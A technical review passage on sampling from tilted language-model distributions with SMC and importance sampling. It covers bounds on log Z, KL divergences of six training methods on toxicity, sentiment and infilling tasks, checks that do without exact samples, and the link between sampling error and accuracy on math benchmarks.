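In 2024, Zhao and colleagues applied two-sided bounds to language models, apparently for the first time. They used small models: TinyStories-33M, which writes simple children's stories, and GPT-2 Medium, which has about 355 million parameters. They scored texts of only 10 to 20 tokens. They used the bounds to compare samplers on a rare target and to measure how far several trained models were from their targets.

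### Sampling a very rare kind of story

The rare target was the set of ten-token continuations of "Once upon a time, there was a" that a classifier rates more than 99% likely to be toxic. The potential was 1 for these texts and 0 for the rest. Zhao and colleagues compared importance sampling with SMC, using either the base model or the twist-induced proposal. They averaged 20 runs for each sampler and each K, with a different exact sample in each upper-bound run.

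The researchers trained the twist, ψ, with their own method, contrastive twist learning. It raises ψ on the openings of target texts and lowers it on the openings that p0 × ψ currently makes likely. Because exact target texts were so rare, they trained on weighted outputs of the sampler instead.

Importance sampling from the base model mostly found no qualifying text. Zhao and colleagues added 10⁻¹⁶ to the potential to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, so a run that finds no qualifying text gives a log Ẑ of about −36. Suppose one text in 200,000 qualifies, so that log Z is −12.2. With K = 1,000, 99.5% of runs find nothing, and the lower bound stays near −36. In an upper-bound run, the exact sample is usually the only text with any weight, so log Ẑ is log(1/1,000), or −6.9. The resulting gap of roughly 30 nats shows that the sampler has failed, but its width depends mostly on the added constant.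 With 10⁻³² instead, the gap would be about 37 nats wider.

SMC with the base model as proposal and the learned twist did much better, though its upper and lower bounds met only at large K. With the twist-induced proposal, the bounds took orders of magnitude fewer particles to meet, and importance sampling, which does not resample, did as well as SMC. Resampling at every step gave about the same results as resampling only when ESS was low.

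The incremental weights explain why resampling adds so little here. With the twist-induced proposal, the weight at every step but the last is the average of ψ after one more base-model token, divided by ψ before it. This weight does not depend on which token the sampler draws at that step. If the twist is consistent from one step to the next, the ratio is 1 for every particle, and resampling has nothing to correct. The large efficiency gain in this experiment therefore came from learning a good proposal and is not evidence that resampling works. Errors in the twist also have little room to build up over ten tokens, so resampling may matter more in longer texts.

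The comparison of K leaves out the texts drawn during training. Zhao and colleagues trained the twist for 5,000 updates with 1,000 particles each, or about five million texts if every update drew a fresh batch. With one text in 200,000 qualifying, rejection sampling would have found about 25 exact samples in the same number of draws. Training is worthwhile only if someone then wants many toxic stories. Each upper bound uses 20 exact samples, which have a 36% chance of missing a kind of story that makes up 5% of the target.

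### From log Z to both divergences

The second use of the bounds is to calculate both KL divergences between a trained model q and the target. The formulas from the previous section do this by combining log Z with averages over q's own texts and over exact samples from the target. This use doesn't involve SMC outputs.

Zhao and colleagues estimated log Z by importance sampling with K = 500 and the learned proposals. They estimated each bound four times, took the midpoint, and used the median over all training methods and random seeds as a common value. The averages came from 2,000 texts from the model and 2,000 exact samples, and had 95% intervals of roughly 0.05 to 0.10 nats. Because the value of log Z comes from midpoints, the resulting divergences are estimates and not guaranteed limits. Guaranteed limits would require using the upper bound on log Z in the formula for KL(q ‖ target), using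 the lower bound in the formula for KL(target ‖ q), and allowing for sampling noise.

Log Z enters the two formulas with opposite signs, so it cancels when we add the divergences. Estimating their sum therefore requires exact samples but no bounds on log Z. An error in log Z shifts a given divergence by the same amount for every model, so it can't change how the models rank on either divergence. It can change the difference between a single model's two divergences.

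Two of the three tasks allowed an even simpler estimate of log Z. When the exact samples come from rejection sampling, the acceptance rate multiplied by the maximum of the potential estimates Z. With 2,000 accepted texts, the standard error of this estimate is about 2%, or 0.02 nats of log Z. The bounds are harder to replace when exact samples come from simulating the condition, as in infilling, because that procedure has no acceptance rate.

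### Six training methods on three tasks

In the toxicity task, TinyStories-33M wrote 20-token texts, and the potential was a classifier's probability that the text was toxic. In the sentiment task, GPT-2 Medium continued "I bought this" for ten tokens, and the potential was a classifier's probability that the text was a one-star review. In the infilling task, TinyStories-33M wrote 15 tokens that should lead into ten given tokens.

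Four of the methods train a twist, and the model q is the twist-induced proposal:

- Contrastive twist learning works as described above.
- The reinforcement-learning (RL) version makes the twist's value for an opening agree with its average after one more token.
- SIXO trains a classifier to tell openings of target texts from openings written by the base model.
- FUDGE predicts from an opening whether the finished text will satisfy the condition.

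The other two train q directly. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) minimises KL(q ‖ target), and distributional policy gradient (DPG) minimises KL(target ‖ q). Each cell below gives KL(q ‖ target) and then KL(target ‖ q), in nats, averaged over five training runs.

| Method | Toxicity | Sentiment | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.93 / 8.87 |
| RL twist | 1.52 / 1.42 | 0.94 / 0.81 | 31.35 / 14.96 |
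| SIXO | 1.71 / 1.98 | 0.73 / 0.59 | 20.34 / 7.43 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 / 2.00 | 1.01 / 0.77 | 60.93 / 19.85 |
| DPG | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.27 / 4.90 |
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.37 / 14.07 |

These are divergences for a single text drawn from q. They don't describe the output of SMC with many particles, which could be much closer to the target.

On toxicity, PPO had the lowest KL(q ‖ target), the divergence it minimises, but a higher KL(target ‖ q) than contrastive twists and DPG. Measuring only the first would have favoured PPO. The sum of the two divergences, which doesn't depend on log Z, is 2.30 for PPO, 2.21 for DPG and 2.18 for contrastive twists, so the three methods are about equally far from the target overall. PPO's higher KL(target ‖ q) is consistent with the worry that it drops part of the distribution, but it is weak evidence alone, because both of PPO's divergences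 would be 1.15 if log Z were 0.17 nats higher than estimated.

Divergences of this size also don't rule out a large omission. A KL(target ‖ q) of 1.32 nats is compatible with a model that produces texts from one half of the target's probability mass only 1.8% of the time, and 1.07 nats with one that does so 3% of the time. The same values could also come from many small errors spread over all texts, and the tables aren't enough to tell which.

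A shorter version of infilling, with two generated tokens and one given token, gives a clearer sign of omission. PPO's KL(q ‖ target) was 0.52, close to the 0.47 of contrastive twists, but its KL(target ‖ q) was 1.09 ± 0.34 (95% interval), against 0.25 for contrastive twists and 0.14 for DPG. PPO's interval is wide but excludes both of those values.

On the full infilling task, DPG beat PPO in both directions of the divergence, including the one that PPO minimises, so the choice of divergence can't explain the result. Zhao and colleagues point to the training data, since DPG learned from exact samples and PPO only from its own outputs. A separate experiment on toxicity supports this explanation. With the same limited number of training texts, DPG reached 1.51 and 1.50 nats when those texts were exact samples, and 2.35 and 2.48 when they were weighted approximations. On sentiment, exact samples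 made less difference to DPG and almost none to contrastive twists.

### What a divergence of 5 or 14 nats means

Importance sampling needs about exp(KL(target ‖ q)) draws, according to a rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis. On toxicity, contrastive twists need about three draws and PPO about four, a difference that hardly matters to a user who can draw K = 10 samples. On infilling, DPG needs about 130 draws, contrastive twists about 7,100 and PPO about 1.3 million, so the DPG model would be a practical proposal for this task and a PPO model nearly useless. The rule is only approximate, and because the divergences are averages over 2,000 continuations, the harder continuations would need many more draws.

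The other direction, KL(q ‖ target), describes the model's outputs without reweighting. For DPG on infilling it is 13.27 nats, so in the geometric mean its outputs are about 580,000 times as probable under the model as under the target. Even the best of the six models therefore writes many openings that don't lead into the given words. On this task, KL(q ‖ target) is larger than KL(target ‖ q) for all six models. They spread their probability over too many texts more than they leave out good ones, although PPO does both.

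Zhao and colleagues print one example each for DPG, SIXO and contrastive twists, each followed by a given continuation that begins "others and make them feel safe". The DPG text ends with "Mia loved to help", which fits the continuation. The contrastive text ends with "Mia liked to", which leaves out the verb before "others". These are single examples, but they suggest how the difference between 13 and 24 nats appears in the text.

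### Have later papers measured both sides?

The most direct successor, *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Kim, Nam and Lee, 2025), uses the same story model, prompt and toxicity classifier, but raises the probability of toxicity to the tenth power. Kim and colleagues drew exact samples from this target by rejection sampling, which works because the potential is still at most 1. Zhao and colleagues had written that they could not obtain exact samples from a target like this. The sampler accepted only 0.06% of draws, but the exact samples made it possible to compute an upper bound on log Z.

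They did not report one. Their method fine-tunes the base model on SMC outputs, retrains the twist for the new model, and repeats. The main measures are how toxic the outputs are and how similar they are to each other. With 50 particles, the outputs moved closer to the exact samples on both measures. This comparison has some value because a sampler that matched the target would pass it, but a sampler could also pass while leaving out whole kinds of toxic story.

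Kim and colleagues also give KL(target ‖ q) for the twist-induced proposal, which fell from 7.97 nats to 7.03 after one round and 7.02 after two. On the paper's own figures, these values look too high for a trained proposal:

- The acceptance rate puts log Z at about −7.4.
- The exact samples have an average toxicity of 0.913, so the average of log φ over the target is at most 10 × log 0.913, or −0.9.
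- The divergence of the target from the untouched base model is the average of log φ minus log Z, which is at most about 6.5 nats.

If all these figures refer to texts of the same length, the base model was closer to the target than any of the three proposals. Training may have made the proposals both more toxic and narrower, so they covered the target less well than the base model. Alternatively, the estimate of log Z behind the reported divergences may have been too low. A pair of bounds, or the acceptance rate itself, would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

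Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), three of whom worked on the 2024 experiments, did not use the bounds in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*. The paper introduced RePULSe, a method that trains a model by reinforcement learning while a second model searches for its bad outputs. The second model is a proposal for a target tilted towards low reward, and the training lowers the probability of the texts it finds. The largest model was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with texts of up to 100 tokens.

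The 2025 paper deals only with sampling, not with estimating normalising constants. It evaluates the trained model by its average return, which is the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model, and by the share of outputs whose reward falls below a threshold. RePULSe achieved a better trade-off between the two than ordinary reinforcement learning. An appendix mentions that this kind of proposal would allow bounds from importance sampling.

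Average return is a one-sided substitute for the bounds. As Zhao and colleagues show in the 2025 paper,

average return = [log Z − KL(model ‖ target)] / β,

where the target is the base model tilted towards high reward. Since log Z is the same for every model, differences in return measure differences in divergence. In their experiment with a 135-million-parameter model, β was 5, so a return that is 0.1 higher means a divergence that is 0.5 nats lower. The distance that remains is unknown without log Z, and the formula gives no information about KL(target ‖ model).

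It also concerns the wrong distribution for judging the search. Zhao and colleagues trained the proposal on KL(target ‖ proposal) so that it would cover as many kinds of bad output as possible. The evidence that it did so is indirect, because it comes from comparing the resulting language model with one trained using the model itself as the proposal. The first model did better. Two-sided bounds would have been difficult to use here because each of the 20,000 prompts has its own low-reward target, which changes as the model learns. The potential exp(−β × reward) also has no known maximum, so rejection sampling would not give exact samples.

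Other work on samplers for language models has used only one of the two bounds or different measures. Loula and colleagues compared samplers using only the lower bound. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues estimated log Z from below and studied how the estimate varied, and Ahmadi and colleagues counted lineages and correct answers. Golowich and colleagues wanted to compare SMC with other methods, and objected that the log Z bound on the divergence applies only to SMC. The three tasks above show that this objection is not a serious obstacle for a model with computable probabilities, but it holds for best-of-N.

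GPT-2 Medium, with ten-token texts, appears to be the largest language model with published two-sided bounds on log Z. Power-SMC and similar samplers run on models about twenty times that size and generate hundreds of tokens. Parameter count is probably not the obstacle, because the number of draws that rejection sampling needs depends on the acceptance rate. If a large model passes a pass/fail test one time in a hundred, a hundred exact samples take about 10,000 draws.

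## How can a sampler be checked without exact target samples?

Rejection sampling becomes impractical when the base model almost never produces an acceptable text. If one text in 100 million passes a test, a hundred exact samples take about ten billion draws. Strong tilts also lower the acceptance rate. In the earlier example, it falls from one draw in 2,200 at β = 10 to one in 44,000 at β = 30. Rejection sampling also needs an upper bound on exp(β × reward), which is unknown for many learned reward models because they can output any real number. The highest score seen so far is not a safe substitute, since the next text may score higher.

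Without exact target samples, a developer can test the sampler on an easier target, check it against the exact solution to a small problem, compare it with one that uses more compute, or use an approximate form of rejection sampling that estimates its own error.

### A target that is another prompt

In the prompt-switching task of Golowich and colleagues, the target is the same model's output under another prompt. This task provides both exact samples and the perfect twist, which for a partial text is its probability under the target prompt divided by its probability under the base prompt.

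The researchers can therefore give the twist an error of known size. They add a prompt that asks for the same story in another style, for example as a news article. For the first h of H tokens, the twist is

ψ = (p_target / p_base) × (p_style / p_target)^(α(1 − h/H)),

where each p is the probability of those h tokens under the prompt named. Early on, the twist pulls the particles towards the wrong style. The error fades as the text grows and is gone at the last token, and α sets its strength.

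Golowich and colleagues ran SMC with 32 particles on Qwen3-0.6B. To study twist error, they made the base and target prompts identical, so a plain draw from the model would be exact. They tested 50 twists, each based on a different style, with 200 runs per twist and texts of 64 tokens. To study the distance between base model and target, they used perfect twists and 50 target prompts, with texts of 32 tokens.

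They measured error by the log-probability discrepancy:

sum over prompts and positions of | average log-probability of the token in the sampler's texts − the same average in target texts |.

The model computes each token's probability from the prompt and the preceding tokens. The prompts in the sum are the base prompt and the target prompt.

Both quantities from their theory predicted this discrepancy. In the twist experiment, the discrepancy had a correlation of 0.81 with the KL divergence of the target's 32-token openings from the distribution that the twist aims for. With perfect twists, the target's per-token divergence from the base model also correlated clearly with the discrepancy.

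Golowich and colleagues warn that their KL estimates include a noisy normalising constant, but this doesn't affect the 0.81 figure. They set α to 2 for that experiment, which makes the exponent 1 halfway through the text, so the target there is the style prompt's own distribution, which needs no normalising. They also found similar results with three other sets of prompts and with α = 1.

These experiments compare inaccurate samplers with each other. Golowich and colleagues chose the discrepancy partly because 32 particles are too few to bring the full output distribution close to the target, even on this task.

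If the discrepancy is zero, the average log-probability at each position is right under both prompts. The average log potential is then right too, since a text's log potential is the difference between its two log-probabilities. But the distribution can still be wrong. Suppose the model answers a question with "Yes" or "No", each with probability one half under both prompts. A sampler that always answers "Yes" has a discrepancy of zero because both answers have the same log-probability, yet it never produces "No", which is half the target distribution. Adding a prompt under which "Yes" is more likely than "No" would reveal the error.

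Estimated discrepancies also need a baseline, because noise alone makes a sum of absolute values positive. Golowich and colleagues count the measure's positive values in all their experiments in its favour, but a perfect sampler would also get a positive score. If token log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 1.5 nats at each position and each of 200 runs supplies one text, that score would be about 5 nats over 64 positions under one prompt. Computing the discrepancy between two batches of exact samples would show how much of a score is noise.

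### Outputs few enough to enumerate

When there are few possible outputs, one can calculate the sampler's output distribution exactly, as in the worked example with its two kinds of text. Phan and colleagues did this for soft best-of-N with eight outputs. They listed every way a batch of K draws can divide among the eight outputs, then weighted the chance that the sampler picks each output from a batch by the probability of that batch. The order of the draws doesn't matter, so K = 10 gives 19,448 cases instead of about a billion, but K = 100 gives about 26 billion.

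They used the exact distribution to check an estimate of the divergence from the base model, but the same calculation gives the divergence from the target. Running the sampler's code many times and comparing the output frequencies with the exact probabilities would also reveal programming errors, such as a missing factor in the weights. Passing these checks shows that the sampler is accurate on that problem at that K, but provides little evidence about real text, where a large share of the target may lie in texts that the base model produces once in a million draws.

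Exact sums are sometimes possible for much larger problems. In *Stochastic Estimation of Transduced Language Models*, Snæbjarnarson, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) pass a model's text through a fixed rewriting rule, such as one that turns bytes into words. The probability that the rewritten text starts with a given string is the sum of the probabilities of all source texts whose rewritten form starts with that string. This sum is the partition function for a pass/fail potential. For a bigram model, in which each byte depends only on the previous one, they computed the sum exactly for ten paragraphs of encyclopedic text.

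In this comparison, two SMC samplers that resample with replacement gave unbiased estimates of Z, but their relative error on the ten paragraphs together stayed near 1 even with thousands of particles. Always estimating zero would give a relative error of exactly 1. The paper's own method, which keeps only distinct particles and adjusts their weights to keep the estimate unbiased, reduced the error to 0.17.

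Snæbjarnarson and colleagues also computed exact values for a GPT-2 model trained on human DNA. Their rule translates DNA into amino acids, and for short amino-acid sequences they could list every matching DNA string. Enumeration therefore works with a neural network if few texts have a non-zero potential. A developer whose rule allows only 5,000 product names could score all of them with the base model and obtain both Z and the target distribution. The developer wouldn't need a sampler for this task, but running one would test the same code that longer outputs use.

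### A more expensive sampler as the reference

When nothing can be computed exactly, the reference can be a sampler too slow for everyday use, such as SMC with hundreds of thousands of particles. *AIDE* (Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka, 2017) shows how to estimate the KL divergence between two samplers' outputs, in both directions, without knowing either sampler's output probabilities.

Their method uses the formula for soft best-of-N from the beginning, in a more general form. The probability that SMC returns a text y is p0(y) φ(y) times the average of 1/Ẑ over runs that reserve a place for y. These are the upper-bound runs described earlier, except that y no longer has to be an exact sample. With one reserved run per text, the estimate is the sum of two differences:

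- the tested sampler's mean log Ẑ when the reserved text comes from the reference, minus its mean log Ẑ in ordinary runs
- the reference's mean log Ẑ when the reserved text comes from the tested sampler, minus its mean log Ẑ in ordinary runs.

On average, this is at least the sum of the two KL divergences between the samplers' outputs. If the reference is exact rejection sampling, the second difference drops out and the first is the bound gap.

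Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka also improve on the bound gap by making several reserved runs for each text and averaging 1/Ẑ before taking the logarithm. This removes the part of the gap that comes from particles the user never sees. In the worked example with K = 100 and an exact reference, the estimate would fall from 1.11 nats towards the true value of 0.97.

The result depends on the quality of the reference. For the same sampler, with one reserved run per text, the expected estimates are:

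| Reference | Estimate (nats) |
|---|---|
| Exact samples | 1.11 |
| Importance sampling, K = 10,000 | 1.09 |
| Importance sampling, K = 200 | 0.47 |
| Any K, if truncation removes rare texts from both samplers | 0 |

A good approximate reference does almost as well as exact samples. In a hidden Markov model simple enough for exact sampling, Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka found that a strong SMC reference and an exact one gave nearly identical results.

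A pass shows only that the two samplers agree. If the outputs are within a total variation distance of 0.05 of the reference, and the reference is within 0.05 of the target, the outputs are within 0.1 of the target. But the distance between the reference and the target is unknown. A reference with the same proposal, twist and truncation as the tested sampler may miss the same texts, so it is better to change these as well as K. Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka call the accuracy of the reference an intrinsically hard problem and suggest first testing the reference on simulated data, for which exact samples exist.

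Disagreement between samplers is easier to interpret than agreement, because it proves that at least one sampler is wrong. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues had no exact values for GPT-2 large, so they compared the estimates of Z from their own method and from the better of the two SMC samplers. With the most particles tested, the estimates agreed within 0.5 nats on one paragraph, but the SMC estimate was 4.7 nats lower over all ten paragraphs. The SMC estimate was probably too low, since the higher of two unbiased estimates is usually closer to Z.

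Comparing a few averages with those of a reference is a much weaker check. Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka demonstrate this with a clustering model, where a common check is to compare the expected number of clusters. A sampler that ignored the data and drew from the prior passed that check, but the divergence estimate clearly showed it was inaccurate.

### Rejection sampling with a guessed maximum

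*Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2021) replaces the unknown maximum weight with a cap B that the user chooses. The sampler draws a text from the proposal q and always keeps it if its weight w is above B. Otherwise, it keeps the text with probability w/B. The kept texts are independent draws from a distribution proportional to the smaller of p0 × φ and B × q.

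If no weight exceeds B, the sampler is exact. Otherwise, it returns texts with weights above B too rarely. Eikema and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between the sampler's output and the target is at most the target's total probability for those texts. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) analyses best-of-N using a related quantity, the share of the target's probability removed by capping the weights. This gives a tighter bound, because rescaling the remaining probability can only make texts below the cap more likely.

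In the worked example, a cap of 999 makes the sampler exact but requires 500 draws per returned text. A cap of 100 reduces this to 91 draws, but the sampler then returns rare texts 9.1% of the time instead of 50%. Its total variation distance from the target is 0.41. The share of the target's probability that the cap cuts off is 0.45, and the share held by texts above the cap is 0.50.

Eikema and colleagues estimate all these quantities by importance sampling with draws from q, which is possible because their sampler's output distribution has a simple formula, unlike that of SMC. But the estimates fail when the draws miss part of the target. In the worked example, 1,000 base-model draws miss part of it 37% of the time, and the estimated error is then zero for any cap of 1 or more. So although the inequality is proven, users have to apply it with an estimated value.

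The check used a million draws, which have a 95% chance of including a given kind of text if the proposal produces it three times in a million. A small estimated error is then good evidence that the true error is small, unless even rarer texts could have enormous weights. Such weights are possible in principle, because with the potential exp(β × reward), β = 20 and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest potential is about 485 million times the smallest.

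One experiment targeted GPT-2 small restricted to texts that mention "Wikileaks", which make up about one in 10,000 of its outputs. The sampler used a model trained towards this target as its proposal. It reached a very small estimated error while keeping a larger share of its draws than filtering GPT-2's own outputs would.

In another experiment, the averages were fairly close to the target's even though the distributions were far apart. The target was a set of biographies in which everyone is a scientist and half are women. With a cap that kept one draw in ten, 99.7% of the texts were about scientists and 44.8% were about women, but the total variation distance from the target was 0.27. Some kinds of biography must therefore be much too common or too rare in ways that neither average measures.

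In a third experiment, the proposal paraphrased sentences by translating them into German and back, choosing each token from the 30 most probable. Truncated proposals like this one cannot reach every text, so an estimated error near zero means only that the sampler is close to the target restricted to the texts the proposal can reach.

### From the test to the real target

A result from an easier task carries over to the real one if sampling is difficult in similar ways on both. The text length and number of particles are easy to match. The target's divergence from the base model at each token and the twist's error matter at least as much, but measuring them on the real target usually requires exact samples, which are unavailable.

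Unlike many alignment targets, prompt switching has a potential that is a product of one factor per token, so evidence about the final potential arrives gradually. The correctness of a mathematical solution, by contrast, may depend on a single step. Golowich and colleagues also designed the twist's error to fade steadily, while a real reward model may score a bad solution too highly until its last line. Tests with one decisive token, or with an error that persists until the end, would be closer to such cases.

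Rankings of samplers seem to carry over between tasks better than the sizes of their errors. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues ran the same samplers with a bigram model on text and on DNA. Compared with the simpler of the two SMC samplers, keeping distinct particles reduced the standard deviation of log Ẑ from 9.78 to 0.17 nats on text, but only from 0.111 to 0.062 on DNA. Errors can also vary widely within a single task. Eikema and colleagues estimated total variation distances of 0.20, 0.42 and nearly zero for three sentences, using the same paraphrasing proposal and acceptance rate (one in 100,000) for each.

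A test that uses the real prompt and reward but a weaker tilt, for which rejection sampling is still practical, can also miss a large error at full strength. Suppose we halve the strength in the worked example by taking the square root of the potential. Rare texts then have potential 31.6 and make up 3.1% of the target. With K = 100, importance sampling returns them 2.4% of the time, so the total variation distance is only 0.007. At full strength, the same sampler has a distance of 0.41. It passes the weaker test because rare texts are such a small share of that target that missing most of them would add little to the distance.

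The exact samples from the weaker test are more useful than its score. A hundred of them have a 96% chance of including at least one rare text. Reweighting the samples by the rest of the potential, which here multiplies the weight of each rare text by another 31.6, would show that texts making up a few percent of the weaker target could make up about half of the real target.

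## Does a smaller sampling error give better answers?

Someone who runs SMC on a mathematics problem usually wants one correct answer, and doesn't care how often the sampler would have used a different method or wording. Reproducing the whole target is a stricter aim. When the target is the base model restricted to correct solutions, the two aims separate exactly. If a share a of the sampler's outputs is correct, then

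KL(target ‖ output) = log(1/a) + KL(target ‖ correct outputs),

where the last term compares the target with the sampler's correct outputs alone, rescaled to add up to one. Accuracy fixes the first term and has no bearing on the second. A sampler that always returns the same correct solution has perfect accuracy, but its divergence from a target with several solutions is infinite. In the other direction there is a guarantee. The total variation distance is at least 1 − a, so a sampler with no error never returns a wrong answer.

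This guarantee helps little in practice, because the user doesn't know the right answer and so can't use correctness as the potential. The user has to use a reward model instead, and even with infinitely many particles, the sampler would only converge to the distribution defined by the reward model's scores.

### SMC on competition problems

Golowich and colleagues tested SMC on MATH500 and on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The base model was a Qwen2.5 model with about a billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter process reward model scored the partial solutions. SMC used 32 particles and resampled after blocks of up to 64 tokens on MATH500 and 128 on AIME. Best-of-N drew 32 independent solutions. Both methods returned the final solution with the highest score.

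Earlier comparisons had mostly reported averages over a benchmark, which could hide many problems where SMC lowers accuracy. Lineage collapse, for example, might leave too few different solutions to choose from at the end. Golowich and colleagues therefore ran each method 100 times per problem. SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-N on the vast majority of MATH500 problems and more accurate on most AIME problems. It also used far more reward-model calls, with up to 32 rounds of scoring per MATH500 solution, compared with one for best-of-N.

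This is good evidence that pruning partial solutions helps, but not that a smaller sampling error helps. Both methods return the top-scoring text, so neither is designed to draw a sample from the target.

### Sharper scores, larger divergence

In a second experiment, Golowich and colleagues tested the link between error and accuracy more directly, on ten MATH500 problems. They varied an inverse temperature λ in the reward model; raising λ pushes the model's scores towards 0 and 1. For each λ, they estimated the χ² divergence between the target's distribution over partial solutions and the one defined by the scores, and measured the accuracy of a randomly chosen final particle. Accuracy was often higher when the divergence was larger, although their theorem on SMC suggests that a larger divergence should accompany worse results.

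They suspect that sharper scores remove bad partial solutions more effectively, while also dropping parts of the target. A small example shows that this can happen even when the original scores are perfect. Suppose a solution can open in three ways:

- Opening A has base probability 20%, and 80% of its completions are correct.
- Opening B has base probability 20%, and 40% of its completions are correct.
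- Opening C has base probability 60%, and 10% of its completions are correct.

The reward model scores each opening with its exact chance of success, and λ multiplies the log-odds of that score. The sampler resamples once, after the opening, and the base model then finishes the texts. With many particles, the results are:

| λ | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | χ² | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
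| 1 | 53% | 27% | 20% | 0 | 55% |
| 2 | 73% | 24% | 2.8% | 1.1 | 68% |
| 4 | 86% | 14% | 0.04% | 101 | 74% |

A fifth of all correct solutions start with C. Dropping texts that start with C accounts for nearly all of the χ² divergence, but it raises accuracy because most of them are wrong. This gain would disappear if a final weighting step could reliably recognise correct answers, because λ = 1 would then also return only correct ones, in the right proportions.

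Whether this is what happened on the ten problems remains open. Changing λ changes both the pruning and the coverage, so the experiment can't separate them, and χ² estimates are unreliable when a few texts have enormous ratios. Three further measurements would help:

- On problems that the base model solves fairly often, rejection sampling gives exact samples of correct solutions. Sorting these by method, and doing the same with the sampler's correct outputs, would show whether whole methods disappear as λ rises.
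- Finishing each partial solution many times gives a nearly unbiased score to sharpen. If accuracy still rises with λ, flaws in the reward model can't be the whole reason.
- The share of the target that the scores make at least, say, ten times too rare would be a better measure than χ². In the example it is 20% at λ = 4, which describes the loss more sensibly than a divergence of 101.

Golowich and colleagues conclude that a theory of such tasks should address whether a sampler covers some part of the target, rather than whether it approximates the whole target.

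### Better lookahead

Results from Markovic-Voronov and colleagues seem to show that a smaller sampling error gives better answers. They compared SMC that scores only the text written so far with a version that also finishes some partial texts to estimate their prospects, using the same reward. The second version was more accurate with all three 7-billion-parameter models tested, by 9.1 to 15.3 percentage points on HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks, and by 2.6 to 8.8 points on MATH500.

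In a test of different particle counts on 82 of the HumanEval tasks, the prefix-only version stayed near 73% beyond 16 particles, while the lookahead version reached 94% at about 144,000 tokens per task. The prefix-only plateau could mean that the sampler had converged to a distribution in which about a quarter of the programs are wrong, or that extra particles kept missing the same good programs.

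However, the comparison doesn't isolate sampling error. The lookahead version generates texts for a target that sharpens each next-token distribution separately. It then corrects only the duplicated texts with low rewards, using Metropolis–Hastings steps for a different target that sharpens the probability of the whole text. The finished texts therefore follow neither target exactly, so the accuracy gain shows that lookahead is useful but not that it reduced sampling error.

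### More particles on the same target

The cleanest way to reduce sampling error is to add particles without changing anything else. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues did this in their MATH500 runs with a 7-billion-parameter model. Increasing the particle count from 8 to 64 lowered the bound on the sampler's error by about 8 nats. Accuracy rose from 74.8% to 77.2%, a net gain of 12 problems out of 500, but the average rise over three random seeds was only 1.5 points.

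The gain was uneven. They used log Ẑ from the 8-particle run to estimate the Rényi entropy for each problem, and divided the problems into thirds by this estimate. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Run | Lowest entropy | Middle | Highest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model, first seed | −1.2 | +3.0 | +5.4 |
| 7B model, second seed | −0.6 | +3.0 | −0.6 |
| 7B model, third seed | 0.0 | +1.2 | +3.0 |
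| 7B model, mean | −0.6 | +2.4 | +2.6 |
| 1.5B model | +0.6 | +3.6 | +6.0 |

One problem is worth 0.6 points here, so the 1.2-point loss in the lowest third is two problems. The steady rise across thirds in the first seed did not recur in the second, where the highest third lost a problem. The difference between the lowest third and the other two does hold up. As a control, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues compared the 64-particle runs with fresh 8-particle runs. In the upper two thirds, the 64-particle runs gained 2.3 points more than the fresh 8-particle runs did, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 4.4.

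Part of the pattern must come from how much room each third had to improve. In the first seed, the 8-particle sampler already solved 94.0% of the problems in the lowest third, so no method could have gained more than 6 points there. It solved 46.7% of those in the highest third. As a share of the problems the 8-particle sampler got wrong, the 64-particle run's gain was larger in the middle third (18%) than in the highest (10%).

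The estimate is still useful for saving computation. In the first seed, rerunning only the 40% of problems with the highest entropy matched the accuracy of using 64 particles on every problem, with 47.5% fewer particles. The saving averaged 34.2% over the three seeds, but achieving this requires knowing the best share to rerun for each seed. With a fixed share of 60%, the saving was 27.5%. Other signals from the same small run do about as well. Choosing problems by the probability of the returned text saved 32.5% on average, and choosing by disagreement among the particles' answers gave slightly higher accuracy when averaged over all possible shares.

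### Why the entropy signal is not a measure of sampler error

The quantity behind this signal belongs to the base model. Z is the sum of the fourth powers of all text probabilities, so it is small when the model spreads its probability over many texts, whatever sampler one uses. Two examples separate entropy from error:

- The model writes six random digits. The entropy is log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. All texts are equally probable and all weights are equal, so a single particle samples the target exactly.
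- The model opens with A nine times out of ten and continues with one of 100 equally likely endings. Otherwise it opens with B, which has only one ending. The entropy is 3.1 nats. The text that opens with B is the most probable one, and after raising probabilities to the fourth power it holds 99% of the target. But the usual proposal, which samples each token at temperature 1/4, chooses B only once in about 6,600 draws. Eight particles miss it in 99.9% of runs, and the estimated entropy is then 4.7 nats.

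A rule that gave more particles to high-entropy problems would spend them on the digits, where the sampler has no error.

The MATH500 results fit this reading. The entropy estimates from 8 and 64 particles ranked the problems almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.953 to 0.965. A measure of sampler error should fall towards zero as particles are added, but the mean entropy estimate fell by only about a tenth. Some high-entropy problems may well have larger sampling errors too, because there are more texts the sampler could miss. Testing that would require exact samples or an upper bound on log Z.

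### When the distribution matters

Accuracy on a single answer is a poor guide to how often a sampler will find a correct answer when a user draws many. Suppose one sampler has a 50% chance of being right on every problem, while another is always right on half the problems and always wrong on the rest. Both have 50% accuracy, but with four independent outputs per problem, the first finds at least one correct answer on about 94% of problems and the second on 50%.

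Azizi and colleagues use this kind of test as evidence of variety. They drew up to 16 outputs per MATH500 problem from separate runs and counted the problems with at least one correct answer. Power-SMC and a much slower Metropolis–Hastings sampler for the same target both reached about 98%, while a model trained with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, levelled off near 90%. The test rules out a sampler that gives the same wrong answer every time, but it can't detect a missing solution method on problems the sampler already solves. Two samplers can also solve the same share of problems at every number of outputs and still return quite different texts.

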